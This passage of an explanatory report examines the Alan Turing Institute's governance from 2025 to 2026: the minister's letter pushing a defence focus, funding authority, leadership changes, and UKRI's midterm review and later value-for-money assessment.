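UKRI had also begun a review of the institute four months before the minister intervened. Its contract notice *PS25055* (2025) records that it paid £15,293 before VAT for a "gateway 3 review" of the Turing between 25 February and 7 March 2025. Gateway reviews are short checks that the government makes at key stages of a project. The notice does not include the review's findings.

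### The letter of July 2025

In July 2025 the science and technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the Turing's chair, Doug Gurr. Kyle wanted defence and national security to "form a core" of the institute's activities, with closer ties to the security services and the armed forces, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ground up, says think tank* (2025). He also asked for work on sovereign capabilities, technology that the UK can build and control itself. The focus on defence would narrow Turing 2.0, which also covered health and the environment, according to Holyrood's *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*. Kyle also wanted changes to the executive team so that its members had a "relevant background and sector knowledge".

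He wrote that the institute "should continue to receive the funding needed to implement reforms". The government would keep the institute's research funding from defence and national security at the current level for three years, but could review the "longer-term funding arrangement" as early as 2026. The BBC, as quoted in Slashdot's *UK Minister Tells Turing AI Institute To Focus On Defense*, also reported that further government investment would depend on "delivery of the vision" in the letter.

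Employees alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw funding unless the Turing did more defence research, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025). Technology Magazine's *Alan Turing Institute Faces Backlash Over Defence AI Push* called the letter an ultimatum, but it is weak evidence on this point because it gave the core grant as £100 million a year, five times the true average.

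The quoted parts of the letter put pressure on the institute by making later funding conditional, but they do not threaten the existing grant. The letter also suggested a review, which the 2024 grant already provided for partway through its term. The accounts show no sign that EPSRC withheld any money. When the trustees signed them in December 2025, five months after the letter, the accounts still listed the full payments up to March 2029. The trustees expected the charity to have enough money for at least another year, and the external auditors identified no material uncertainty about that.

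Kyle may have been blunter in private, in which case the staff's allegation could be accurate even though the letter does not support it.

### Who could decide

Kyle had no authority to close a project or dismiss an executive.

| Body | What it could decide |
|---|---|
| Science and technology secretary | UKRI's budget and the conditions on it |
| UKRI and EPSRC | The size and terms of the Turing's core grant |
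| Founder members | Changes to the constitution, and a shortlist for one trustee each |
| Trustees | Strategy, budget and the choice of chief executive |
| Charity Commission | Whether the trustees are meeting their legal duties |

The Higher Education and Research Act 2017 lets the science secretary direct how UKRI spends its budget, but ministers must have regard to the Haldane principle, under which expert evaluation should guide decisions on individual research proposals. Kyle wrote to the Turing instead of directing UKRI, and two ministers later played down the letter's force. According to Parallel Parliament, Patrick Vallance told Parliament in September that Kyle had been "proposing" changes. Baroness Lloyd used the same word in November when a parliamentarian asked how the government would protect research outside defence.

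The trustees could legally have refused. Their duty is to the charity's purpose of furthering education in the data sciences for the public benefit, which allows defence research but does not require it. However, government grants and contracts supplied about three-quarters of the Turing's income in 2024/25, so refusing would have risked the institute's future.

Ministers also cited the institute's independence when it suited them. Both directors of the Turing's public policy programme left in 2025, and a parliamentarian asked whether the programme would close. Vallance replied that the Turing was an independent organisation and was handling its consultations internally. Yet in the same week he said the government was working with UKRI and the institute to deliver Kyle's vision. Both statements can be true, but together they make it hard to hold anyone responsible for a closure.

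### The institute's reply and the complaint

In a reply published on 15 August, Innes and Gurr agreed to "step up" work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities, calling this the institute's duty at a time of national need. They promised to continue work on health and the environment where it supported the government's aims and the interests of private and philanthropic funders. In a separate letter seen by the BBC, Gurr wrote that defence should not be the "sole focus".

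Girolami's figures from April show that the institute had already decided on most of the project closures before Kyle's letter. The letter may have influenced which of the remaining projects survived. Some of the press treated the closures as a result of the letter. The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK gov's defence, security and sovereignty AI* reported in August that a "significant" number of projects would end because of the new direction.

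Meanwhile, whistleblowers had complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, accusing the institute's leaders of misusing public money and failing to deliver on its mission. They also alleged a "toxic internal culture", according to an opinion piece in UnHerd (2025), which dismissed the complaint as the work of staff whose projects the institute had cut. Some of them may have had that motive, but the allegations could still be true, and the letter of no confidence came months before the list of surviving projects.

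The Turing's own whistleblowing procedure has a weakness when a complaint is about the leadership, as this one was. Investigators can come from outside, but the audit committee and members of the executive team review the results. The policy does require the Turing to manage conflicts of interest.

The institute's accounts offer limited evidence on the charge that public money was misused. The trustees approved the 2024/25 accounts in December 2025, about four months after the press reported the complaint, and the outside auditors concluded that they gave a true and fair view of the institute's finances. But auditors do not judge whether a charity spent its money wisely or delivered on its mission, so their opinion does not address much of the complaint.

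### A change of leaders

Innes resigned on 27 August 2025, the month after Kyle had called for changes at the top, and announced it on 4 September. In a statement quoted by Computer Weekly, she said that the institute's transformation was concluding and that it was "the right time for new leadership". Kyle's letter, the staff revolt and the end of the restructuring are all possible reasons for her resignation, but the public record does not show which was decisive. Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as science secretary in the September reshuffle.

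The change of minister made little difference to the Turing's course. At the end of October the institute launched a programme centred on defence, national security, health and the environment (Claridge, *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*, 2025). One new mission was to protect energy, transport and other essential infrastructure from cyberattack (Think Digital Partners, *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities*, 2025). The board also commissioned Blythe Crawford, a former air commodore who had recently commanded the UK's Air and Space Warfare Centre, to advise on how the Turing could support the government's defence aims.

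Gurr left in spring 2026 to chair the Competition and Markets Authority. By then, the trustees had chosen George Williamson as the next chief executive, to start in May, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’*. More trustees were due to reach the end of their six-year terms during 2026. The institute would have a new chair and a new chief executive when it had to respond to UKRI's midterm review.

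### The argument over a single focus

The government's main argument was that a publicly funded body should answer to the public's representatives. A DSIT spokesperson said it was fair for the department to have some input on the Turing's future because the institute was "heavily reliant on public funding", according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, said the institute had spread itself too thinly and fallen behind the frontier of AI research, and wanted the whole board replaced.

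The think tank also accused the Turing of ignoring defence and national security, which the accounts contradict. The institute's trading company, which handles its defence and security partnership, brought in £14.4 million in 2024/25, or 29% of the institute's income. GCHQ, MI5 and the Ministry of Defence were already partners. Kyle was asking the Turing to expand defence and security work that it already did on a large scale.

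Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, objected to making defence "virtually the exclusive domain" of the institute, though not to defence work itself. He suspected the government of using defence to cover for management failures. He also wanted the Turing to give ministers "dispassionate advice" on ethics and regulation. A staff member who had consulted colleagues argued that a single focus was "too narrow" because AI is useful for many national priorities.

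The Turing's reliance on public money justifies checking whether it spends that money well, and the 2023 panel had already found that the institute needed clearer priorities. But neither fact shows that defence should be the priority. To show that, the government needs to argue that a national institute can do something in defence that universities and companies cannot.

A reasonable argument of that kind is that defence researchers need secure premises, cleared staff and access to secret data, which it would be wasteful for every university to arrange separately. But much the same applies to weather forecasting with the Met Office and the use of NHS records. Innes and Gurr had proposed that the Turing should do science that industry or individual universities "cannot or would not" undertake, a test that all three fields would meet. This test could keep the portfolio small without limiting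 it to one field.

Clement-Jones's worry about independent advice is harder to answer. An institute that needs the government's approval for its next grant may hesitate to tell ministers that their plans for AI are unwise. This was true before Kyle's letter, but the letter made this dependence more obvious.

It is still unclear what happened to the Turing's work on ethics and policy. According to accounts of a private meeting after Innes resigned, leaders told staff that ministers had no interest in digital society and policy. They reportedly also suggested that health and environment work might continue with non-government funding, before stressing the government's priorities. In its December report, the Turing still described a "developing" Digital Society and Policy function that would respond to demand. This is a smaller commitment than a standing research programme, because the work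 depends on someone requesting it.

### The midterm review

UKRI announced the findings of its midterm review on 2 April 2026, two years into the five-year grant. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* praised the Turing's scientific excellence, staff and partnerships. But the review concluded that overall strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory".

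UKRI called the review independent and referred to a panel, but the announcement does not name the panel's members or explain how they reached their conclusions. Readers cannot see whose views might be missing, as they could with the 2023 review, for which EPSRC published the panel's terms of reference, membership and list of interviewees. The announcement also does not make clear whether "value for money" meant too little research for the price, research on the wrong subjects, or poor evidence of results.

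The panel made five main recommendations:

- a clear, single-purpose mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core
- stronger and more transparent governance and setting of priorities
- the return of external scientific advice and scrutiny
- closer ties with the institute's main stakeholders, with seats for them on the board
- an agreement with EPSRC on how to assess value for money

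The first goes further than Kyle's letter because the panel wanted the institute to have a single purpose, whereas Kyle had asked for defence to be "a core" of its activities. That purpose includes national resilience, which could reasonably cover forecasts of floods and extreme heat and some public health research, but a study of heart disease would be harder to fit in. How much of Turing 2.0 survives will depend on how the Turing and UKRI define resilience.

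The call to bring back scientific advice implies that the institute had given some of it up. For 2024/25, the only advisory group the Turing listed apart from the board's own committees was a Strategic Partners Board, which advised on its research portfolio. Partners who pay for research can judge whether it is useful to them, but they are not well placed to judge whether the institute should be doing something else. After ending so many projects, the Turing particularly needed outside scientists to test its choices.

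UKRI did not specify which stakeholders should sit on the board. If the panel meant defence and security bodies, the recommendation would give some of the Turing's largest customers a part in governing it. That would create a conflict similar to the one EPSRC had as both funder and member. The board had only just reached parity between independent trustees and university nominees, so new representatives could also upset the balance the 2024 constitution was meant to secure.

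The fifth recommendation reflects badly on EPSRC as well as the Turing. One condition of the £100 million was a plan with milestones and performance measures, due in March 2024. Two years later, the panel still had to ask the two organisations to agree on how to judge value for money. They may have had measures that the panel found inadequate, but even so, EPSRC had paid or committed £37 million for the first two years without a satisfactory way to tell what it was getting in return.

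UKRI said that it would help the Turing and its incoming chief executive draw up a plan and "critical success factors" by September 2026, with an independent assessment to follow. It did not announce a cut or make the remaining payments depend on the result. But Charlotte Deane, the UKRI official responsible for AI, left the possibility open by saying that UKRI was prepared to make "difficult changes" in the national interest.

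### The assessment of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* reported that a review had found "positive progress" on value for money and that the institute was on the right trajectory after a turbulent period. This was probably the independent assessment UKRI had promised, since it came about two months after the plan was due. But the newspaper calls it a "midterm review", UKRI's name for the exercise it had announced in April, so it may instead be a further stage of that review.

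An independent judgement that the September plan is sound would meet the test UKRI set in April, whereas a progress report would show only that the Turing had started to improve. Either way, "positive progress" is weaker than "satisfactory", and it concerns value for money, which was only half of the April criticism.

The Turing is due to receive £43 million over the last two years of the grant, 2027/28 and 2028/29. The November finding makes a cut to that money less likely, because UKRI would now struggle to justify one on grounds of value for money. A cut would also be disruptive, because the first of the two years begins in April 2027 and the Turing would have only four months to adjust its staffing and research plans. UKRI has more freedom over what happens after March 2029, when the grant ends and the institute will need a new one.
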